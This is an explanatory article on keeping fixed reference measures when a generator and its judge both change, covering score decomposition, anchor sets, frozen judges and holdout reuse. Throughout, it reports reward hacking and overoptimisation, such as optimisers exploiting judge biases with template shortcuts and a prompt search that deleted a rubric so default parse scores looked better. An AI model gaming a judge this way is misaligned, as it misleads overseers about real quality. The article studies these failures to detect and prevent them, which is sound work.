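# Fixed reference measures for tracking progress when the generator and its judge both change

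## Why a rising score may not mean better outputs

Developers improve many AI systems in a loop, because people cannot mark everything a system produces during training. The *generator* is the model or agent being improved. The *judge*, which may be a single model or a model with a prompt and a list of criteria, scores the generator's outputs. The *optimiser* is the procedure that changes the generator so that its outputs score higher. The mean score usually climbs over many rounds, and developers report the climb as progress. To check this claim, they need a *reference measure*, a way of measuring quality that stays fixed across updates and plays no part in training.

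For example, a team might build a summariser for forum posts. A language model judges each summary against its post and gives it a mark out of ten, and an optimiser adjusts the summariser to earn higher marks. Over a month, the mean mark rises from 7.0 to 7.6, but during that month the team also switches the judge to its provider's newer model. The two mean marks alone cannot show whether the summaries improved.

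*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) documented part of the problem early. Researchers optimised a series of summarisers against one unchanging judge, some lightly and some very hard, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation people liked them less and less, until the judge's scores were inversely related to human preference. Given a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, one heavily optimised summariser wrote of a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. It used nearly the same words for a post about a landlord and a broken fridge.

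### Judges and optimisers

The judge in that experiment was a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs and returns a single number. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to score an output or pick the better of two. Many such judges use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria met. A summary that meets criteria of weight 3 and 1 but misses one of weight 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

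Optimisers use these scores in different ways. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores the generator's outputs, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In prompt search, a second model rewrites the generator's instructions, and the procedure keeps whichever version scores best, without changing the weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for each input and returns the one with the highest score, leaving both weights and instructions unchanged.

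*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats training a model, editing prompts and picking the best of several drafts as one problem. Each method moves the delivered outputs towards those the judge marks highly, including those it marks highly by mistake. A team that only edits prompts or picks the best draft therefore has the same reason to doubt its scores as a team that trains a model.

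### What two scores can establish

Write S(g, j) for the mean score of generator g under judge j on a fixed set of inputs. The summariser team knows S(g0, j0) = 7.0 and S(g1, j1) = 7.6. The difference splits into two parts:

S(g1, j1) − S(g0, j0) = [S(g1, j1) − S(g0, j1)] + [S(g0, j1) − S(g0, j0)]

The left bracket compares the two generators under the new judge. The right bracket compares the two judges on the old generator's outputs. Both contain S(g0, j1), which nobody measured. If it is 7.0, the whole gain comes from the generator. If it is 7.9, the new judge added 0.9 and scores the new summaries 0.3 lower than the old ones. The reported scores are consistent with both cases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Running the new judge on the old summaries gives the missing score, if those summaries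 were saved.

The symbol j has to identify one exact combination of model weights, prompt, rubric, decoding settings and parsing code, and a change to any of them makes a new judge version. To imitate a silent judge change, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model and gave it a stricter scoring prompt. Parsing code can also affect the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prototype in which an optimiser rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned prose without ratings, and the parsing code filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection rule promoted the prompt with no rubric.

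### Four causes of a rise

A score can rise because the outputs are better, the judge is more lenient, the outputs have come to fit the judge's weaknesses, or more optimisation was applied. Each cause leaves different evidence when it acts alone.

| Cause of the rise | Old outputs, scored again by the current judge | Reference measure | Comparison at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outputs | Same scores as before | Rises | Rise remains |
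| More lenient judge | Higher scores than before | Flat | Rise remains |
| Outputs fitted to the judge's weaknesses | Same scores as before | Stalls or falls | Rise remains |
| More optimisation effort | Same scores as before | Often rises, may later fall | Rise disappears |

In the simplest case, the new judge is more lenient and adds the same constant to every score. As Wahi points out in the comparison of optimisers, such a judge still ranks outputs exactly as before, so best-of-n has nothing new to exploit. But the score curve jumps on the day the judge is replaced, even though the outputs haven't changed. Such shifts are large enough to matter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that one newer judge scored identical research proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than its predecessor did.

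Outputs that fit the judge's weaknesses are harder to spot, because the judge may not have changed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias depends on the output, for instance on its length or how confident it sounds. An optimiser can therefore raise the score by increasing the bias without changing the quality.

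In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a training run in which the score kept rising after the model had stopped improving. They trained the model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another model family graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and fell below its step-240 level by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%.

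The gap between the judges' scores proves little, since one judge may be stricter. The change in direction is better evidence, because a fixed bias shifts a whole curve up or down and cannot make one curve turn downwards while the other rises. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change. They therefore examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

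In *overoptimisation*, the judge's score keeps rising while quality on a better measure stalls or falls. In one of the production loops in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, prompt search led the system to wrap every explanation in certain stock terms that the judge gave credit for. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. The definition should include stalling because nothing got worse in this case, so a test for decline would have missed it.

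This problem also affects language models that judge by writing out their reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against such judges and rated the stories with a separate, frozen judge. Under one trained judge, the writer's rating, computed from the frozen judge's head-to-head comparisons, reached 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. The frozen judge is itself a model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, so the drop is relative to that judge and does not directly measure what readers would think.

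A reference that uses the same rubric as the training judge also cannot reveal faults that the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a training judge with a panel of three stronger models applying the same rubrics. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that judge newly credited early in training and 65% later. A stronger training judge removed most of that error. Yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the model from before training, because the rubric rewarded completeness and left out faults such as wrong facts and padding.

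More effort per task, such as extra attempts, raises scores even when neither the model nor the judge changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) shows that if one attempt passes with probability p, at least one of two independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.4, that is 0.64. A real system's attempts are correlated, which changes the size of the gain, but a system with five attempts will still tend to beat the same system with one. Users may receive better answers, but the underlying generator has not improved, so a fair comparison gives the old generator the same number of attempts.

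Researchers often express optimisation effort as distance from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) computes it for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 12,500 samples give a distance of only about 8.4. Overoptimisation tends to worsen with distance, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the gap between judged and true quality grows predictably with it.

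Effort can also turn into exploitation, as a small model in Wahi's comparison of optimisers makes plain. A generator has five possible outputs, with these probabilities, judge's scores and true qualities:

| Output | Probability | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

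The judge scores common outputs almost correctly but makes large errors on rare ones. With a single sample, the mean score is 0.30 and the mean true quality is 0.31. Best-of-8 raises them to 0.78 and 0.68. Best-of-64 raises the score further to 0.93, but quality falls to 0.35. With 4,096 samples, the score reaches 1.00 and quality drops to 0.10. An accuracy test on ordinary outputs would have included few examples of d and e, which together make up 4% of such outputs.

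### Keeping the judge forever, or changing it constantly

If the judge never changed, the right bracket in the equation would always be zero. But a shortcut that earned credit from a fixed judge once would earn it at every later step, and the judge might also stop distinguishing good outputs from better ones. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) follows the training of a virtual try-on model, which produces pictures of a person wearing a chosen garment. The judge failed 11% of rubric items in the first five steps but only 3% around step 40. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because common methods learn from differences among several outputs for the same prompt. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge with strong accuracy on a fixed test set gave almost the same score to all four candidates in every group examined, which left the optimiser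 little to learn from.

Several recent systems update the judge for this reason. *J-Zero* (2026) does so to keep its scoring suited to the latest generator. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that a coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. Their system also added a code reviewer to the benchmark's tests, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of replacing a judge.

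Teams that use a hosted model may be forced to change it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, a month after the measurements for one of its comparisons, the hosting service had withdrawn four of the eight models.

Replacing the judge j in every round is no better, because the right-hand bracket is then unknown each time and no two neighbouring scores share a scale. A fixed correction cannot repair this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that mark essays and found that severity shifted at each one, with the direction and size varying even within a model family. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each further round gains less. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that retraining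 may reinforce the judge's blind spots when the new training data consist of outputs the old judge selected.

### A fixed reference, stored outputs and a schedule

The workable approach is to let both the generator and the judge change while keeping enough fixed to tell the changes apart. A fixed reference measure reveals outputs that score well only because they suit the judge. *VeriFine* (2026), a method for training models to reason about physical tasks, keeps a separate judge built on human annotations for this purpose. It treats a widening gap between training reward and performance on a fixed evaluation set as a sign that the training judge needs improvement.

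Stored outputs make it possible to compute S(g0, j1), the number missing from the summariser team's calculation. They cannot reveal exploitation that began after the team stored them, so they do not replace a reference. They do remain usable after the models that wrote them are gone. The researchers who lost access to four hosted models could still rerun much of their analysis because they had saved 293 raw outputs as well as the summary figures.

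Changing one part at a time keeps one bracket at zero. Iacob and colleagues freeze the judge for a stretch of search, replace it only at set checkpoints, and then discard the scores that depended on the old one. They compare results across stretches only where a fixed set of correct answers or human labels supports the comparison. The public leaderboard *M-GATE* (2026) applies a similar rule to reporting. It treats scores as comparable within one version of its judge panel and labels older scores with the version that produced them. Changes to the optimiser also need to be scheduled separately. If a team goes from one sample to eight in the same week as it installs a new generator, it can't separate the effects of the two changes, even with the judge frozen.

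## Choosing a reference measure and keeping it out of training

The summariser team's reference measure should be independent of the working judge, so that the two are unlikely to overrate the same summaries. It should also be sensitive enough to distinguish a good summary from a slightly better one. Teams mostly choose among five kinds of reference.

| Reference | Cost | Independence from the working judge | Ability to separate strong outputs | How long it can stay frozen |
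|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Effort to write, little to run | High, if the tests stay hidden | Poor once most outputs pass | Until outputs pass nearly everything or the task changes |
| Human-labelled anchor set | Expensive labels, cheap reuse | High, because people set the labels | Depends on the number of hard cases | Indefinitely as a file, but new outputs may stop resembling its items |
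| Frozen open-weight judge | Computing time for every score | Moderate, lower if it shares a model family or rubric | Limited by the judge's own ability | As long as the team keeps the files and the judge can still follow the outputs |
| Panel of outside judges | Several model calls for every output | Moderate to high, lower if the judges share components | Varies with the panel's members | Often briefly, because providers withdraw hosted models |
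| Fixed comparison model | Answers stored once, then one judge call per output | Only that of the judge making the comparison | Good when the two models are close in quality | Until new generators nearly always win |

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of stored items with human labels or known correct verdicts. A team can use it to check a judge, but needs something else to score the generator's new outputs. For open-ended work, a sensible default is a frozen judge whose accuracy the team has checked on the anchor set, plus executable tests for the parts of the task that allow them.

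### Executable tests

An executable test runs the output and checks the result, so it needs no judge. It suits code and calculations. For a summary, it can check little more than the length or which names appear.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used held-out tests to measure how far a search would mislead a judge. A language model wrote small Python functions in twelve rounds of eight, and the search built each round on the two highest scorers so far. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a language-model judge. The held-out tests measured whether the functions were correct, and their results never reached the search. On a task of merging intervals that overlap or touch, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the held-out tests. The winning function merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which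 do not touch. The visible test used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which a correct function also merges. Randomised inputs in the held-out tests exposed the fault immediately.

Before paying for any runs, Gozel had also written a rule for admitting tasks to the study. The rule excluded all four tasks, one because the generator solved it too easily for a gap to open, and three because their held-out suites were too coarse to measure one. Gozel reported all four anyway and called the rule a design error. The interval suite had only three checks, so a function could score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The checks exposed a fault in nine functions out of ten, but they could not distinguish between two functions that fail the same check when one is nearly right.

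The number of checks is a poor guide to a suite's resolution. Gozel counts only *reachable* checks, which are those that at least one known wrong solution fails despite passing every visible test. Twelve of the thirteen held-out checks qualified. Gozel also tested the suites on sixteen deliberately broken functions, and the suites caught all but one. Tracing each check back to its task description revealed two that required behaviour the description didn't mention. One of these had raised the mean correctness of the faulty interval functions from 0.52 to 0.68 in the first run, because even broken functions passed it.

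### Frozen judges and outside panels

A frozen judge can score any new output, which makes it a natural reference for summaries, advice and other open-ended work. If the judge is an open-weight model, the team can download the exact weights and keep them indefinitely.

A judge's ability limits its usefulness, and a larger model is not always more able. Gozel asked two judges to solve each task three times. The larger judge solved the interval task once, while the smaller one solved it all three times. When the smaller one served as the judge in the search, only 4 of 96 functions earned a high score but failed the held-out suite. The test cost about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the larger. A team that knows the answers to some tasks can run the same test before it freezes a judge.

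Gozel mainly studied *commit-first judging*, in which the judge solves the task before seeing a candidate and then accepts only candidates that match its answer. This eliminated misleading scores on the interval task in both runs. On a task of parsing durations, however, the judge's own answer was wrong, and the number of misleading scores rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. In one of those runs, the functions ended up exactly as correct as the judge's answer. A frozen judge keeps such a mistake for the whole project, which is a good reason to pair it with tests or human labels.

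Giving a frozen judge known solutions can keep it useful for longer. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues showed in *Graders Should Cheat* that a judge given the solutions can assess problems beyond its own ability. Gozel accepts that reference answers improve a judge's agreement with human raters, but points out that the judge still gives the only verdict, so nothing in the setup can contradict it.

Outside judges from other model families can reveal faults peculiar to the working judge. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) tried this on 40 attempts at a chat-based exam. The working judge gave the top grade to 20 of them, and one outside judge gave it to 2. Two outside judges agreed exactly with each other on 65% of attempts, but each agreed with the working judge on only about a third. Their agreement doesn't prove the outside judges right, since models trained on similar data can make the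 same mistakes.

Judges that share components are also less independent. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), a second judge re-marked 207 runs and gave 79% of them the same score. Both judges worked from the output of one code analyser, so any bias in the analyser affected both and could not show up as disagreement.

How a team picks its panel also matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that received 1 mark from one examiner and 7 and 8 from two others. A developer who keeps the judges that agree best with the examiners' average will discard any that share the first examiner's reading. Adding more judges chosen this way does not make the panel more diverse.

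### A fixed comparison model

A team can also store one model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and have a judge compare every new generator's answers with the stored ones. The score is the new generator's win rate. The team has to freeze the judge as well, because a new judge may choose differently between the same answers.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (ACL 2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested 22 comparison models, which they call anchors, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Five judges each compared every pair of models, about 866,000 comparisons in all, which produced a full ranking for each judge. They then measured how well the ranking from a single anchor matched the full one, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

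Models of middling strength worked best as comparison models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B gave a τ of 0.96, while the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, gave 0.82, the lowest of all 22. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the others. Very weak models cause the reverse problem, since prompts on which all the others win don't help rank them either. When the researchers compared the rankings with human votes, τ differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst comparison models, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. The choice of comparison model therefore deserves as much care as the choice of judge.

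The choice of comparison model also affects how many prompts a team needs. When two generators are each judged against the comparison model, a prompt helps rank them only if their verdicts differ. Averaged over pairs of models, verdicts differed on 45% of prompts when the comparison model was o3 and 61% when it was o3-mini. If one generator does better on 55% of these prompts, a one-sided sign test at the 5% level needs 617 of them to detect the difference with 80% power. That requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 and 1,012 with o3-mini, both more than Arena-Hard has. If the generator does better on 60%, the totals fall to 341 and 251.

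Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a direct comparison when a natural baseline exists. A loop usually has one, either the generator now in use or the one from the start of the project. If a separate comparison model is necessary, a small pilot helps in choosing it. With ten prompts and at least three models, the researchers could reliably identify the least informative choices. As generators improve, a comparison model of middling strength becomes weak relative to them, so the team will eventually have to replace it.

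### What to freeze

For a model-based reference, the team should store every part of the judge version, along with the items and labels:

- the model's weights, with a hash, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, and the software that runs them;
- the full prompt and rubric, including any text that an evaluation package adds;
- the decoding settings, such as temperature and maximum length, and the number of calls the team averages;
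- the parsing code, including what it does when it finds no score;
- the items, meaning the inputs, any stored outputs and any comparison model's answers;
- the labels, with the instructions that raters followed and the rule for combining their marks.

Changes to some of these parts are easy to overlook. Gozel found that an update to DeepEval, a widely used evaluation package, had changed three prompt strings. Changing the parser can matter even more. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) checked an automatic grader against human labels on 153 data-analysis tasks. The grader recognised 26% of the correct answers when the parser took the last number in the output, and 86% when the parser searched for the passage most relevant to the question. On a progress chart, switching parsers would have looked like a large improvement in the agent.

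A dated API snapshot, a hosted model with a release date in its name, is less certain to stay fixed than stored weights. The team cannot hash the weights or inspect the software that serves them, so it has to trust the provider not to change either. *LLM Judges as Raters* notes that several of its model identifiers were aliases, which a provider can point at a new model. In that study, one provider withdrew a judge between the Portuguese and English halves, and updates within a model family changed average essay marks by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Providers also restrict settings. Gozel's larger judge did not accept the temperature parameter, so it ran at the default instead of the planned zero. A team that has to use a hosted judge should save every raw response and re-score some anchors on a schedule to catch unannounced changes.

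### Designing an anchor set

Suppose the summariser team publishes only summaries that score at least 7 out of 10. It wants anchors that show whether a judge gets this decision right for each kind of post.

The anchors and near copies of them must stay out of training. If a forum post has several summaries, they should all go into the same set, or the generator may train on a post that later appears in the reference.

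The anchors should also cover the whole range of quality, because a judge's bias can vary with quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, it did so on three of four sets of English essays. Compared with human raters, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two sets, and harsher on weak essays in a third. A correction estimated from average summaries may therefore be wrong for excellent ones. The anchors should include outputs from several generators, including some produced by heavy optimisation, because a judge's rare but large errors appear there.

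More anchors belong near the decision threshold, where small errors change the outcome. In the essay study, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, the most severe of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Correcting its average with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, although its average was about right.

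Finally, the team should stratify by task, which means fixing the number of anchors for each type of post in advance. With 400 anchors and four types, it could take 100 from each, with half of those scoring between 6 and 8. Such a set contains more borderline cases than real traffic does, so to estimate average quality in use, the team has to weight each group by its share of real traffic.

Human labels need checking as well. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, two people who re-marked ten exam transcripts agreed exactly on six. They had combined the marks for separate portions in different ways, and a single rule removed half the disagreement. The team should settle such rules before labelling starts and record where each label came from. In Wahi's field report on production loops, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories in a code-quality benchmark, and a model tuned to their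 scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with that benchmark is mostly agreement with the model. Label errors can also do direct damage. In another of Wahi's loops, a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt.

### How many anchors to label

The required number depends on the smallest change the team wants to detect. To compare two judge versions, it runs both on the same anchors and subtracts one score from the other for each item. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences and n the number of anchors. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable average shift is

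δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With σ = 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Anchors | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.084 |
| 400 | 0.042 |
| 1,600 | 0.021 |

Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many anchors. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a σ of 0.30 means that the two versions disagree on about 9% of items. The same limits apply within each stratum, so with 400 anchors split equally among four types of post, the smallest detectable shift is 0.042 overall and 0.084 for a single type.

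In practice, σ is often smaller than 0.30, so fewer anchors are needed. In the essay study, σ ranged from 47 to 104 points out of 1,000, or roughly 0.05 to 0.10 on the same scale. Twenty anchors were enough to detect four of the five version changes with at least 86% power, but the smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100. In the audit of table-top experiments, 37 of the 207 paired scores rose by one point, six fell by one and one rose by two. These counts give a σ of about 0.45 rubric points and a standard error of about 0.03, so the average shift of 0.16 is about five standard errors from zero.

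Correcting a judge's average takes fewer anchors than detecting a small shift. In the essay study, the typical error across judges fell from 191 points without correction to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining error came mainly from disagreements about individual essays, which a correction to the average cannot remove.

### How a reference leaks into the loop

A reference loses its value when the loop starts to fit it. This happens most directly through training on the reference's items, which can occur by accident if someone adds failed cases from every log to the training data. A generator that works as an agent may also find stored answers in its environment, so the reference should be kept where the agent can't access it. Gozel computed held-out results only after each batch was final and used an automated test to confirm that the search code could not import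 the held-out suite.

A search can also fit a benchmark by exploiting regularities in the visible items, without access to the hidden ones. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) audited searches in which language models proposed the solutions and found sixteen cases where the winning solution's gain did not transfer to held-out instances.

A reference can also leak through the judge. If developers keep rewriting a judge's rubric until it agrees with the anchors, that agreement no longer shows how well the judge will do on other items. A generator trained against this judge also receives information about the anchors indirectly. Zheng and Hsu avoided the problem by using their human labels only for evaluation after the fact, not for adjusting prompts or thresholds.

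Leakage through people is the hardest kind to prevent. A developer who reads the summaries that failed the reference will think of a fix and add it to the prompt. The next generator then suits the reference better than it suits new posts, even though no training code used the reference. Ending a run early because the reference score has dipped has the same effect. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate on training cases rises and the held-out rate does not. The warning is useful, but a team that repeatedly revises the prompt in response to it is using the held-out cases for selection.

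When a team uses the reference to pick the best of several checkpoints, which are copies of the generator saved during training, the winner's score tends to be too high. Suppose a team has 20 equally good checkpoints and measures each with a standard error of 2 points, which is what about 625 pass-or-fail items give at a pass rate near 50%. The highest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner looks 1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points too good, although it is no better than the others. The excess is 2.3 points with 5 checkpoints and 5.0 with 100.

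Checkpoints from one run usually answer the same items, so they share part of their error. An unusually easy set of items raises all their scores and does not affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess in the highest score halves to about 1.9 points. Selection also distorts comparisons between generators when one was chosen from more checkpoints than the other. If the old generator was the best of 5 checkpoints and the new one is the best of 20, the new one starts with an advantage of about 1.4 points, assuming independent errors.

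### Separate sets for training, selection and audit

The remedy is to score the winner on items that played no part in choosing it. This takes a training set, a selection set and an audit set. The optimiser may use the training set freely. The team uses the selection set to pick checkpoints and prompts, tune the judge and decide when to stop. It opens the audit set only after making those choices, and reports the audit score as progress. If the team sends an audit failure back to the developers for repair, those items become part of the selection set.

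Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measured how much this separation matters. They studied *skills*, written procedures or code that an agent loads before a task and an optimiser revises after each round of practice. They ran six methods on six benchmarks and withheld the test tasks until each method's final skill was fixed. Of the 36 skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Only 5 of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, while 13 kept part and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

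For example, an optimiser revised an instruction to require a summary file for every task, instead of only for tasks that needed one. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5. Another revision in the same run raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. A judge that read only the text predicted that both revisions would do harm, so the researchers had to run them to find out which one did.

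The judge needs separate sets as well. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a system that improves its metric and its skills together. The metric combines small detectors, each looking for one kind of flaw. A search adjusts the combination to agree with ten anchors and to favour consensus on unlabelled outputs. The researchers then audit the metric on a second anchor set that the search never uses. Ten anchors can steer a search, but at σ = 0.30 the smallest shift they can detect is about 0.27, so a separate audit is essential.

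On code generation, database queries and report writing, the system's held-out gains were 88% to 110% of those from the same skill loop with true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards around the anchors, the metric collapsed into a detector with no useful content. Even with the safeguards, some report-writing skills came to exploit the rubric, and an independent judge detected this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding one detector. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. That judge was also a model, so the result supports the repair but doesn't establish whether human readers would agree.

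### Limiting what repeated checks reveal

An audit set works perfectly only the first time it is used. Fresh items for every check would solve the problem, but human labels are expensive, so teams reuse the set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger of reuse with random data in *The reusable holdout*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to them. An analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

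Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm through which the analyst queries the held-out set. For each query, it compares the training average with the held-out average. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with added noise. In the experiment with random labels, this stopped the classifier from overfitting the held-out set. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that expose overfitting stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as a weakness and proposes a method that covers a wider class of hypotheses.

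*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a simpler reason for releasing less information about the results. If the answers so far fit into k bits, the analyst has seen one of at most 2^k possible histories, which limits how closely later choices can fit the data. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 histories. A single score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places allows about as many, so a team that asks only whether a generator passed can check about ten times as often for the same leakage.

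*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) turns the idea into a rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The tuning-free version uses a margin of s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the team's previous best. For 400 items and s = 0.30, the margin is 0.015. This is one standard error, which is weak evidence of improvement, so the rule limits leakage but does not replace a proper test before release.

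The researchers tested the rule with an attack that requires no skill at the task. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would score about 61% after 1,000 submissions, according to a normal approximation, while its accuracy on new items would stay at 50%. Under the Ladder, only a small bias remained.

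The mathematical guarantee is loose for small sets. The worst-case error grows like (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n items. Ignoring constants, 100 submissions scored on 400 items give a worst-case error of about 0.23, far larger than the gains most teams hope to detect. The error can be much smaller in practice. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition and found little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who use a held-out set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following something like the Ladder.

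That protection weakens when several teams share one reference. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, under the Ladder, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, apart from logarithmic factors. Five groups sharing an audit set therefore need about five times as many items as one group. They should also keep a common log of every check to tell when the set has been overused and needs replacing.

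## Deciding when to update the generator, the judge and the optimiser

Once the reference is in place, the summariser team can start changing the loop. The reference will show whether the summaries improve, but the order and timing of the updates determine whether the team can tell which change improved them.

### Updating together, in turn or at different speeds

Some methods update the generator and the judge together at every training step. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the generator writes several answers to each query, a reward model scores them, the optimiser updates the generator, and a further update adjusts the reward model. The usual argument, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) repeats, is that a reward model trained on a fixed set of outputs becomes unreliable once the generator produces outputs unlike them. But the reward model in the first paper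 also takes the generator's internal activations as input, so a team that had stored only the text of old answers could not rescore them without the old generator.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a reward model as the judge. A second reward model, large and frozen, simulated the human choices that would normally train the judge. The offline schedule collected every choice on the starting generator's answers, trained one reward model, and optimised the generator against it. The periodic schedule retrained the generator and the judge from their starting points after every 25,600 choices, using all the choices so far, and the latest generator wrote the next answers. The online schedule updated the generator and the judge after every 64 choices.

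For the same number of choices, the periodic and online schedules did much better than the offline one. An online version that also selected the most informative pairs needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the offline schedule achieved with 200,000. Shorter periods are known to help the periodic schedule too, but each period requires another training run from scratch. The researchers measured progress as a win rate against the starting generator on held-out prompts, so the rapid changes of judge did not affect the comparison. But the same stand-in made the training choices and gave the final verdicts, so the experiment could not reveal faults in the stand-in.

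Alternating updates is a middle course. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. The model is trained on answering for 50 steps, then on rubric writing for the next 50, while a small frozen model applies the rubrics throughout. Each stretch of rubric training still produces a new judge version, because the rubric is part of the judge.

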